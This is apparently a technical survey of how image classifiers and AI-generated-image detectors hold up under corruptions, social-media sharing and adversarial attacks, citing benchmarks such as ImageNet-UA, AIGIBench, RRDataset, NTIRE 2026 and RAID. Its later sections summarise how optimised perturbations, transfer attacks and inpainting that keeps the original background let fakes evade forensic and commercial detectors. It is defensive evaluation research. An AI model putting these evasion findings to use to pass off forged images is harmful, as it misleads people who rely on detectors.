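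Each attack is a function $A(x,\delta)$ of an image $x$ and a list of settings $\delta$. For snow, $\delta$ controls the intensity of each flake scattered over the image. ImageNet-C places snow at random, but here the attacker has full access to the model and uses PGD to find the most harmful settings within a limit on the size of $\delta$. Because the limit applies to the settings rather than the pixels, the snow can cover the image as visibly as real snow.

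The main benchmark uses eight attacks. Four are adversarial versions of familiar damage: snow, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic stretching. The others overlay wood grain, coloured polygons or a textured noise, or shift the colour channels within horizontal bars. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of model $f$ against attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_A$. Kaufmann and colleagues used a study with people to check that the pictures remain recognisable at the medium strength, which they use for their main results. Defenders may not train on the eight attacks.

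Before optimisation, these changes lower accuracy moderately, much as ordinary corruptions do, and models that do well on ImageNet-C tend to do well on them. After optimisation, accuracy drops sharply, and the models that do well are more like those that do well against standard attacks. Because the type of damage stays the same, most of the difference must come from the attacker's search.

The most direct comparison is DeepAugment with AugMix, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 20 points in tests by Modas and colleagues. On ImageNet-UA, it raised accuracy only from 1.0% to 1.8%. (Kaufmann and colleagues' main table lists the ordinary ResNet-50 at 1.6%, which would leave almost no gain.) A method can therefore greatly improve accuracy on randomly corrupted images and still barely help when the corruption is chosen to fool the network.

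Other methods did better. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy against the most harmful of the eight attacks.

| Model | Clean images | Standard attack, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks of limited length | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, with extra training data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
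| ViT-base, trained on standard attacks | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without labels, has the highest UA2 without any training on attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as a sign that general progress in computer vision has brought some worst-case robustness, but the gain varies by attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large labels 39.1% of images correctly under elastic stretching, 4.0% under snow, and none under the JPEG attack. Like ordinary JPEG corruption, this attack changes images in compressed form, but it picks the changes to fool the model.

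Augmentation may still be useful when added to training on attacks. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals, gave a UA2 of 15.0% on its own. Training on standard attacks with a budget of 4/255 gave 37.3%, and combining the two gave 45.1%. The combination also gave better accuracy on clean images than training on attacks alone.

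UA2 takes the worst case within each of eight attacks, then averages the results with equal weight, as if the attacker had to pick an attack at random. An attacker who can choose will do at least as well as the last column indicates, and better still by choosing separately for each picture, so DINOv2's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 14.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven further attacks for tuning defences and for fuller tests, and any of these could lower that figure.

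## How forensic detectors are tested with corruptions

Compression that hardly affects object recognition can stop a forensic detector from catching fakes. The InternVL models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost less than one point under JPEG compression at quality 20. At the milder quality 50, five of the eleven detectors in a 2025 benchmark recognised fewer than 1% of fakes. The results differ because detectors use different evidence from object recognition models.

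### Traces in the fine detail

A classifier can recognise a dog from its outline, but a generated dog has much the same outline as a real one, so many detectors look for faint traces of the way a generator computes its pixels. Generators commonly start from a small grid of values and enlarge it in stages. One way to double the width is to insert an empty column after every existing one and fill the gaps with a filter. The filled columns differ slightly from the original ones, which leaves a faint pattern that repeats every two pixels. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves from coarse to fine, shows this pattern as a peak.

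*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) describes such peaks in images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, leave similar peaks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) averaged the Fourier spectra of images from several generators in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* and found a distinctive pattern for each generator. A detector that has learned one generator's pattern can easily miss fakes from another.

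Ordinary post-processing weakens or erases the traces that forensic detectors look for. For example, if neighbouring columns are alternately a little too bright and a little too dark, halving the picture's width by averaging each pair cancels the pattern. Blur has much the same effect.

JPEG compression uses some of its largest rounding steps for the finest wave patterns. At quality 50, the standard step for the finest brightness pattern is 99, so any strength below 49.5 is rounded to zero. A strength of 8 corresponds to a typical change of 1 in the pixel values, so in a smooth part of the picture, compression removes this pattern if it typically changes pixels by less than about 6 on the 0–255 scale. At quality 90, the limit is just over 1. The dog's outline survives because it consists mostly of coarser patterns, which have smaller steps.

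*DailyBench* (2026) reports that detectors generally get worse as JPEG quality falls from 90 to 50, and that blur badly hurts those that depend on fine detail. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that makes detectors depend less on texture. The method improved PatchCraft, a texture-based detector, by almost 19 points at quality 95, but at quality 50 the retrained detector did worse than the original. *FAIR* attributes this to the visible edges that heavy compression adds between blocks.

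### Coarser cues from pretrained models

Other detectors use features from a large model already trained on a vast collection of images, such as CLIP or DINOv3. The developers leave that model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features. Cozzolino and colleagues trained one on 162,000 fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and as many real photographs. With the largest DINOv3 model, the average AUC was 0.988 over ten generators, two of which have quite different designs from Stable Diffusion. The average was 0.849 with OpenCLIP, an older and smaller model.

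The DINOv3 detector's accuracy stayed fairly stable under resizing and under compression down to quality 55. Strong blur and noise made it miss more fakes, but it hardly ever flagged a real photograph as fake.

One experiment tested what a detector responds to by using a diffusion model to turn 1,000 real photographs partly into noise and then remove the noise. With a modest amount of noise, the regenerated copies looked almost identical to the photographs, but the detector's score still rose quickly towards "fake". The subject of the picture can't explain that rise, because both versions show the same thing.

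They then built hybrids that combined the low frequencies of the photograph with the high frequencies of its regenerated copy, or the reverse. The detector's score depended mostly on which image supplied the low frequencies. Putting a narrow band of the photograph's lowest frequencies into the copy was enough to change the answer from "fake" to "real". Resizing and JPEG compression leave these frequencies nearly intact, which would explain the detector's stability.

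A further measurement suggests where the coarse differences come from. Inside the diffusion model, each image is a block of numbers. Let $p_j$ be the share of the total variation among images that lies along direction $j$. The effective number of directions is

$$\mathrm{ED}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big)$$

The measure equals the number of directions if the variation is spread evenly across all of them, and 1 if it all lies along a single direction. The regenerated copies scored lower than the originals, so the diffusion model seems to reproduce only part of the variety in real photographs.

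The experiments used only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and for the hybrids Cozzolino and colleagues kept only photographs whose copies the detector usually flagged. The experiments show that a detector can work without relying on an image's subject, but a detector may still use the subject when it helps. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's features group images by subject more than by whether they are real. If most of the cat images in a training set are fake, a detector built on those features could learn to treat a cat as a sign that an image is fake.

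### How the usual test differs from ImageNet-C

A typical detector paper uses two labels, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet-C, and only a handful of corruptions. For example, *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) tests JPEG compression at qualities 90, 80 and 70 and resizing to 75% and 125%. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, use blur, noise, cropping and JPEG compression at three strengths each. The settings also tend to be milder than those in ImageNet-C, where the mildest JPEG setting is quality 25. Compression can make a detector fail long before it makes the picture hard to recognise.

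Researchers report AUC or accuracy at a fixed threshold, without dividing by the errors of a baseline such as AlexNet. When a test set has equal numbers of real and fake images, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A detector that labels every image real therefore scores 50%, even though it detects no fakes. Reporting accuracy separately for real and fake images reveals this failure.

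AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but an AUC on corrupted images is hard to interpret without the AUC on clean images. Sonoda and Srinivasan compared detectors that need no training on fakes, using images from 34 generators. They report that under corruption the AUC of earlier methods often fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank real images as more suspicious than fakes. But two of those methods, AEROBLADE and HFI, already had AUCs of 0.389 and 0.401 on clean images, so corruption can't be the main cause of their low scores.

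One detection method adds faint, fine-grained noise to an image and measures how much CLIP's representation of it changes, on the theory that real images change more. It scored 0.881 on clean images and lost accuracy under stronger noise and JPEG compression, so a detector that uses a pretrained model can still depend on fine detail.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's test corruptions, but forensic researchers routinely train on the corruptions they test with. In the comparison in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error*, all but two of the models were trained with the same augmentations. This is reasonable for a product, since websites compress and resize pictures, but the test then measures how well the detector handles processing it saw in training.

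*Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes training a detector on clean and degraded versions of each image so that it learns to treat them alike. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on degraded images from 64.0% to 73.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.2% to 85.3%. JPEG compression was the hardest corruption, and paired training helped most with it, by 16 to 18 points.

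### Detectors that learn to recognise JPEG files

Differences in compression can also bias a test before anyone applies a corruption. Real photographs in research collections usually come from the web as JPEG files, while researchers save generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found this difference in all six widely used datasets they examined, although one stored its mostly JPEG-compressed photographs as PNG files. A detector trained on such data can score well just by calling compressed images real.

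Suppose a detector labels compressed images real and uncompressed images fake. If only the real images in the original dataset are compressed, it classifies every image correctly. If someone then compresses all the test images, it labels every image real, and its accuracy drops to 50% on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images. A detector that used traces left by the image generator could show the same drop if compression erased those traces, so we can't tell from the drop alone which cue a detector used.

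To separate them, Grommelt and colleagues used real photographs, which contain no generator traces to erase. They started with uncompressed portraits and a ResNet-50 detector trained on Midjourney fakes from GenImage, one of the six datasets.

| Portraits saved as | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recognised as real | 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

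As JPEG compression increased, the detector classified more of the portraits as real. This suggests it had learned to associate compression artifacts with authentic images.

They then retrained the detectors with both classes compressed at JPEG quality 96. Average accuracy across generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on images compressed at quality 95, and from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60. Matching the compression removed a false clue, but 55.1% is still close to chance, so heavy compression probably also destroys genuine traces of generation.

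Image size is another false clue, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary in size. When Grommelt and colleagues matched real and generated images in both size and compression, the average accuracy of ResNet-50 detectors across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though less than a quarter of the training images remained.

Other groups have found the same problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs because of it. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a detector trained on JPEG-compressed data classified images by their compression artefacts alone.

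Compressing randomly chosen training images makes the real and fake images more alike but doesn't fully solve the problem. Real photographs that were already JPEG files are then compressed twice and the fakes only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces. A fair test needs real and fake images that start with matching formats, qualities and sizes and then get the same post-processing.

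### Blur and JPEG as training tools

Training detectors on blurred and compressed images became standard after *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that it could help a detector recognise fakes from generators not used in its training. Earlier detectors had often failed on such fakes.

"CNN-Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now" (Wang et al., 2020) trained a ResNet-50 detector on 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by ProGAN. Each training image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a separate 50% chance of being JPEG-compressed at a random quality from 30 to 100. The detector was then tested on images from ProGAN and ten generators it had not seen in training. It was scored by average precision, which is high when the detector ranks fake images as more suspicious than real ones and is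 about 50 out of 100 for random guessing.

| Fakes from | No blur or JPEG | Blur only | JPEG only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| SAN (sharpens small images) | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake (swaps faces) | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 90.1 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 90.8 |

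Training with both blur and compression greatly improved detection of images from several GANs, even though the test images had neither added. It also made the detector more robust when Wang and colleagues blurred or compressed the test images. But the average score hardly changed, because the scores for SAN and face swaps fell by 30 and 32 points. SAN's fakes differ from real photographs mainly in fine detail, so a detector that has learned to ignore fine detail will probably miss them.

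Grommelt and colleagues suggest another reason for the gains. Most of the real photographs in the 2019 training set had been JPEG-compressed, and the fakes had not. Compressing some of the fakes during training would make compression a less reliable clue that an image is real, which could also help detectors on images from unfamiliar generators.

In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) tested detectors of fake faces on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar datasets and post-processed images. They concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for real-world use.

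### AIGIBench

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, introduced AIGIBench, which covers newer generators and reports accuracy on real and fake images separately. They retrained eleven detectors on 144,000 images, with fakes from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on 25 sets. These include images from GANs and diffusion models, face swaps, and fakes collected from social media.

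They also tested three corruptions at one strength each. The first is JPEG compression at quality 50. The second is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, presumably on a 0 to 255 scale, which would be a fifth of the mildest noise in ImageNet-C. The third halves the image's width and height by dropping pixels, then enlarges it again. Each table cell gives the percentage of real images recognised as real, followed by the percentage of fakes caught.

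| Detector | Clean | JPEG | Noise | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 98.2 / 11.6 | 94.3 / 17.2 | 97.7 / 2.6 | 99.8 / 1.8 |
| CLIPDetection | 73.3 / 71.5 | 91.1 / 33.0 | 78.3 / 58.7 | 77.0 / 66.6 |
| FreqNet | 65.9 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 48.5 | 74.7 / 63.1 |
| NPR | 93.8 / 41.9 | 100.0 / 0.2 | 98.5 / 6.2 | 94.8 / 34.3 |
| AIDE | 88.1 / 67.0 | 98.9 / 1.5 | 93.0 / 22.4 | 74.8 / 27.4 |
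| SAFE | 96.8 / 63.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 16.2 |

CNNDetection, the method of Wang and colleagues, still caught 95% of ProGAN's fakes but very few from most of the newer generators, so its average is low even on clean images. Among the other detectors, CLIPDetection, which uses CLIP's features, held up best under compression, although it missed two-thirds of the compressed fakes.

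SAFE had the highest overall accuracy on clean images, but after compression it labelled every image as real. Accuracy rose on real images and fell almost to zero on fakes, as would be expected if detectors had learned to treat JPEG damage as a sign of authenticity. Compression could also have this effect by removing traces of generation, if a detector labels an image as real whenever it detects no such traces.

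Noise cut the share of fakes that NPR caught from 41.9% to 6.2%, but its average precision fell only from 73.9 to 68.5. NPR still ranked the images almost as well as before, so a different threshold would have caught many more fakes. JPEG compression lowered average precision to 59.2 for NPR and 48.7 for SAFE, so a new threshold would help NPR only a little and SAFE not at all.

Many detectors shrink every image to a fixed size before analysing it, which can also damage the evidence they rely on. When Li, Yan and colleagues cropped the test images instead, SAFE's average precision rose from 68.6 to 82.6 and NPR's from 73.9 to 81.9. Most of the accuracy gain was on real images. Training with rotation, colour changes or masked regions helped little.

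The benchmark's fakes from social media had undergone whatever processing the websites applied. CLIPDetection caught 55.5% of them and SAFE only 16.4%. Unfamiliar generators and editing probably contributed, so one can't attribute the misses to compression alone.

### RRDataset

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent images through real services instead of simulating post-processing. Their RRDataset has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, many about wars, disasters, politics and other sensitive subjects. They sent each image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X. They also made a re-digitised copy of each image by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or a projection.

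They tested 17 detectors. They trained 16 of them on GenImage and fine-tuned them on part of RRDataset. The training code for the other, C2P-CLIP, was not available, so they used its published weights. They also asked ten general vision-language models, without training them for the task, whether each image was real. The table again gives the percentages of real images recognised and fakes caught.

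| Detector | Original | After sharing | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 95.5 / 93.5 | 95.1 / 92.8 | 96.2 / 64.3 |
| DIRE | 98.3 / 89.7 | 97.9 / 90.3 | 98.9 / 1.4 |
| AIDE | 78.9 / 79.0 | 78.8 / 74.7 | 83.1 / 76.0 |
| UnivFD | 64.9 / 64.8 | 70.8 / 44.6 | 75.7 / 36.2 |
| SAFE | 88.2 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 0.9 | 98.8 / 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 / 96.3 | 90.0 / 79.4 | 76.9 / 69.2 |

SAFE caught more of the original fakes than any other detector but almost none after they were shared, much as in AIGIBench. DIRE has a diffusion model reconstruct the image and measures the difference between the image and its reconstruction. It was unaffected by sharing but failed completely on photographs and scans of fakes. Robustness to one realistic kind of processing is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another.

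Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that AIDE did well because it uses CLIP's features. That can't be the whole reason, since UnivFD also uses them and lost many more fakes. AIDE caught 1.5% of fakes after JPEG compression in AIGIBench, but 74.7% after sharing in the RRDataset test. Fine-tuning on RRDataset may account for much of the difference, and the messaging services may also have compressed the images less than JPEG quality 50 does. A detector's robustness score may therefore not hold for the same method trained on other data.

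The study also included 192 people, who each judged 120 images. They caught about 42% of fakes on average, and only 23% when the fakes showed sensitive subjects and had been shared online. After seeing a few labelled examples, they judged another set and caught about 56% of the fakes. Some of the gain may come from practice with the first set, but people apparently adjusted to degraded images with very little help.

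### The NTIRE 2026 challenge on generated images

The largest of these tests was a public competition at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration and enhancement held with CVPR. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 108,750 real images and 185,750 images made by 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The training set used 20 openly available generators. Most of the strongest generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, appeared only in later stages.

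To avoid false clues, the organisers wrote the prompts for the fakes from descriptions of the real images, so both classes would show similar subjects. They also matched image sizes, proportions and JPEG qualities between the two classes.

They then transformed half of the test images. For each one, the program drew between one and five transformations from different groups, such as noise, blur and compression, and applied them in sequence, each at a random strength. Real and fake images went through the same process. For example, an image might be cropped, then have noise added, and finally be compressed twice.

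The competition used 36 types of transformation, with 12 in the training set, 22 in the open test and 24 in the hidden test. Many of the types in the tests were new, such as changes of perspective and compression by neural networks, but the tests also included training types such as JPEG compression and lens blur. The organisers used their own detectors to find out which types were hardest. They therefore chose the transformations with some reference to detectors, unlike the 15 original corruptions, but didn't fit them to the competing models.

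In total, 511 people registered, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The table gives each leading team's AUC, averaged over the two tests. The ranking uses only the transformed images.

| Team | Pretrained models used | Clean | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | six DINOv3 models | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| Ant International | two DINOv3-7B models | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | EVA-CLIP | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
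| INTSIG | five models, including DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 | 0.9897 | 0.9130 |
| vincentlc | SigLIP 2 | 0.9527 | 0.8730 |
| UESTC | two CLIP and two SigLIP models | 0.9729 | 0.8679 |
| Reagvis Labs | CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-02, with a noise-based detector | 0.9452 | 0.8603 |
| PSU | seven models of several types | 0.9227 | 0.8408 |
| Shallow Real | DINOv3-Large | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

(INTSIG's clean scores on the two tests average 0.9853, slightly less than the printed 0.9897.)

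Shallow Real's AUC was only 0.002 below that of the winner, MICV, on clean images, but 0.139 below it on transformed ones. Given pairs of one fake and one real image, MICV put 0.26% of clean pairs and 2.8% of transformed pairs in the wrong order, about 10 times as many. Shallow Real did so for 0.47% of clean pairs and 16.6% of transformed pairs, about 35 times as many. Both AUCs on clean images were too close to 1 to show this difference.

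Shallow Real was an exception, but the two rankings disagree on only two of the 28 pairs among the other eight teams. The difference between MICV and Ant International is far too small to be meaningful with about 2,500 transformed images.

The two leading teams combined large pretrained models, large training sets and several levels of distortion. MICV trained on millions of images, including fakes from commercial generators. Ant International used about a million images and trained on copies with up to six distortions in a row. Shallow Real added one public dataset to the official training images, and used a single model and the organisers' own distortion program. The leaders differed from Shallow Real in several ways, so the results don't show how much each difference mattered. Vincentlc's detector was trained only on distorted images, also made with the organisers' program, but reached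 only 0.8730.

Some teams also adjusted their training to suit the test. TeleAI-TeleGuard looked at the validation images and added three distortions to its training that seemed to match them, including speckle noise and colour casts. This makes sense in a competition, but it makes the final score a weaker measure of how the detector would handle unfamiliar processing.

A few of the transformations came from attacks on watermarks, the hidden signals that some companies put into generated images so that software can identify them later. One type alters an image to disturb its representation in CLIP or another network, and another, WMForger, comes from research on forging watermarks. These transformations test whether a detector still works on an image that someone has altered to defeat a watermark check, which could well happen in practice. They don't cover attacks in which someone searches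 for a change that makes that particular detector classify an image as real.

The CLIP-based transformation might come a little closer to that for detectors built on CLIP, since it disturbs the features they use. But it isn't designed to make a detector classify an image as "real". The published scores also combine all the transformations, so a detector could fail on every image altered this way and still have a high AUC.

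### The NTIRE 2026 deepfake challenge

The same workshop held a separate competition on manipulated faces, with 337 participants. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes fakes made by putting one person's face on another or by changing someone's expression and movements. Much of each fake is therefore a real picture, whereas the other challenge used images generated from scratch.

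The organisers supplied only 1,000 training images, with common but fairly strong noise, blur, compression, resizing and colour changes, and let participants add other public data. The public test added salt-and-pepper noise, black-and-white filters and a faint, enlarged copy of the picture laid over the original. A private test for the leading teams had two more unusual degradations and another method of making fakes.

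| Team | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.9218 | 0.9168 |
| INTSIG | 0.8901 | 0.8824 |
| AntInternational | 0.9234 | 0.8691 |
| Reagvis Lab | 0.8430 | 0.7934 |

The best AUC was lower than in the challenge on generated images, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the fakes, degradations and training data all differed. Hopf and colleagues also don't report separate scores for clean images, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the degradations.

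Each test had 500 real and 500 fake images, so an AUC near 0.92 could vary by about 0.01 by chance. The tiny difference between the top two teams on the public test therefore doesn't show that either detector was better. Ant International's AUC fell by 0.054 on the private test, which is probably too much to be chance and suggests that its detector handled the added fakes or degradations less well.

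ShallowReal won the deepfake competition, but nearly the same design came ninth in the competition for fully generated images, with the lowest robust score in the published table. In this case, the top-ranked deepfake detector would have been a poor choice for detecting fully generated images.

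## What corruption tests miss about attacks on forensic detectors

Corruption tests don't cover fakes that someone has deliberately altered to pass as real. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) reports that the detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept an AUC above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blur. Changes optimised to evade detection cut the AUC to 0.0005 when the attacker had full access to the detector and to 0.22 when the attacker had none. Later work covers many more detectors, including commercial ones.

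### Random and optimised changes of the same size

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a ready-made collection of attacked images for testing detectors. They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, with matching file formats and compression. They altered all 24,000 images to mislead seven detectors at once, using three attack programs at three perturbation budgets each (8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255), which gives 216,000 altered images. Their main results come from one of the three programs.

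They also compared the attack with random noise under the same limits. They left out each detector in turn, prepared the attack on the other six, and measured how much of its clean AUC the one left out lost. The average loss was 64.8% at the smallest budget and 86.8% at the largest. Random noise reduced AUC by only 9.8% to 15.9%, so even the strongest noise did far less harm than the weakest attack. The noise was about 28% shorter than a change that uses the whole budget, which is much too little to explain the difference. The noise-distance argument predicts this gap between random and worst-case changes.

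The table gives results for each detector at the middle budget. On unaltered images, their AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

| Detector | AUC, attack on the detector itself | AUC, attack prepared on the other six | Clean AUC lost to the second attack | Loss if JPEG compression follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| Corvi and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 0.00 | 0.13 | 87.0% | 83.2% |
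| Cavia and colleagues (small patches) | 0.00 | 0.36 | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| DRCT (ConvNeXt) | 0.03 | 0.20 | 78.2% | 73.9% |
| DRCT (CLIP) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 97.6% | 55.3% |
| UnivFD (CLIP) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 86.5% | 45.2% |
| Koutlis and Papadopoulos (CLIP) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 94.3% | 67.2% |

An AUC of 0 means that the detector scored every real image as more suspicious than every fake. Values this low are possible partly because Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well. A forger who alters only fakes would usually lower the AUC by less. Attacks on real images also matter, though, because some people want a real photograph to look fake, for example to discredit it as evidence.

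In the RRDataset test, online sharing hardly affected DRCT with a ConvNeXt network. In RAID, the same design ranked most pairs of real and fake images in the wrong order, even though the attack was developed using only other detectors. The two models were not identical, since Li, Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on part of their own data.

### Detectors that RAID's makers did not attack

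A ready-made collection has to work on detectors that played no part in making it. Eddoubi and colleagues tried nine. They built four by training simple classifiers on features from existing image models, and these lost between 13% and 28% of their AUC at the middle budget. Other groups had trained the remaining five, which had the following AUCs.

| Detector | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
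| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| D³ | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Of the five detectors, DDA was the best on clean images but the second worst under attack at every budget. Every detector lost accuracy, but seven of the nine lost much less than the seven detectors in the first table did.

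They also submitted 50 real photographs and 50 fakes, before and after alteration, to two commercial services. Sightengine detected 66% of the original fakes and none of the altered ones. Hive detected 60% of the originals and 44% of the altered ones. With only 50 fakes, chance could explain part of Hive's drop but not Sightengine's.

Eddoubi and colleagues warn that their images can show that a detector isn't robust but can't show that it is. A detector that fails has been defeated by changes someone found without access to it, but passing shows only that it withstood these particular images. In their results, for example, changes prepared on any one of the three CLIP-based detectors reduced the AUC of Wang and colleagues' detector by at most 5.5%. A tester with only those images would have called it robust, yet an attack on the detector itself reduced its AUC to zero.

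### INP-X: a change that nobody optimised

A change to an image can defeat a detector even if nobody has searched for the detector's weaknesses. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a photograph, such as one face in a crowd. They collected 30,000 matched sets, each with a real photograph, the usual output of an inpainting model, and an "INP-X" version with the same generated region but the photograph's original pixels everywhere else. All three images went through the same JPEG compression.

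The table compares INP-X with ordinary corruptions of the usual inpainted images. Each cell gives overall accuracy, followed by the percentage of fakes caught.

| Detector | Usual inpainting | JPEG, quality 80 | Blur | INP-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 92.6 / 86.2 | 83.1 / 68.0 | 69.8 / 40.6 | 55.5 / 12.0 |
| Hive | 91.4 / 83.4 | 88.5 / 78.0 | 90.5 / 82.0 | 54.8 / 10.2 |
| Corvi and colleagues | 94.2 / 89.0 | 80.3 / 61.1 | 76.8 / 54.1 | 55.4 / 11.4 |

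Hive handled compression and blur well and still missed about 90% of the INP-X images. The overall accuracy of about 55% makes these failures look milder than they are, because the detectors continued to label almost all the real photographs correctly. The published figures allow a check on this. If a test has equal numbers of real and fake images, a detector that catches a share $r$ of the fakes, and is right in a share $p$ of the cases where it says "fake", wrongly flags a share

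$$r\left(\frac1p-1\right)$$

of the real photographs. For Sightengine this is about 1% both under JPEG compression and on INP-X. At the same false-positive rate, it therefore caught 68% of fakes in one test and 12% in the other.

#### What the detectors were responding to

Most current inpainting models compress the whole photograph into a smaller block of numbers, generate new content for the chosen region, and then decode the result back into pixels. Decoding slightly weakens fine detail, and in the usual output this happens across the whole image, even where nothing was supposed to change. The generated region is often tiny by comparison, and half the regions in the collection take up about 4% of the image or less.

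Nebioglu and colleagues varied the background and the generated content separately to find out which one the detectors used. The detector of Corvi and colleagues flagged 1% of real photographs as fake, but 91% when the researchers compressed and decoded the photographs without generating anything. The generated content made almost no difference, since the detector flagged 89% of the usual inpainted images and 88% when the researchers put the original content back into the edited region but kept the decoded background.

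The trace is real evidence that a generator processed the file, which an investigator would want to know. But users want to know whether the picture shows something that never happened, and the trace doesn't establish that. A detector that relies on it will flag a genuine photograph that has passed through similar software and will miss a forged face in an otherwise untouched photograph.

Standard corruption tests are unlikely to reveal this dependence. Compression and blur weaken the trace everywhere but usually leave some of it, whereas INP-X removes it completely from the background. The INP-X images were not fitted to a particular detector, so they are closer to a corruption than to an attack, but the usual tests leave out this kind of corruption. Common editing tools already have settings that keep the original background. Corvi and colleagues' detector was between 57% and 58% accurate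 on images from three of these tools, so a user could evade the detector without knowing it existed.

Detectors that use coarser evidence can still be vulnerable. The accuracy of C2P-CLIP, which builds on CLIP's features, fell from 69.6% to 56.2%. B-Free, whose developers had tried to remove such false clues from its training, fell from 97.4% to 81.1%, and its accuracy on INP-X was only 56% for edits that covered at most a fifth of the picture.

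### How realistic the attacks are

#### Attackers may have no access

Companies rarely publish their detectors, so an attacker usually has to rely on transfer attacks, which are prepared on other models. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how often this works. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, which differed in network design, pretraining and the kinds of fakes in their training data. They prepared attacks on each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them on all the others.

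Mamede and colleagues' two attacks succeeded against another detector 7% and 20% of the time on average. These figures support the objection, since an attacker who picked a practice model at random would usually fail. But an attacker can try more than one, and the success rate was 64% when the researchers counted a fake as successful if any of its altered versions passed. They had excluded practice models with the same network design as the target and those trained on all of the target's fakes.

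The 64% is an upper figure for these detectors. It applies to an attacker who can make 60 or 80 altered copies of each fake and find out which of them works. Anyone who can upload images to a public detector and see the results is in roughly that position. The 7% or 20% is closer for an attacker who has a single chance to fool a detector they can't consult.

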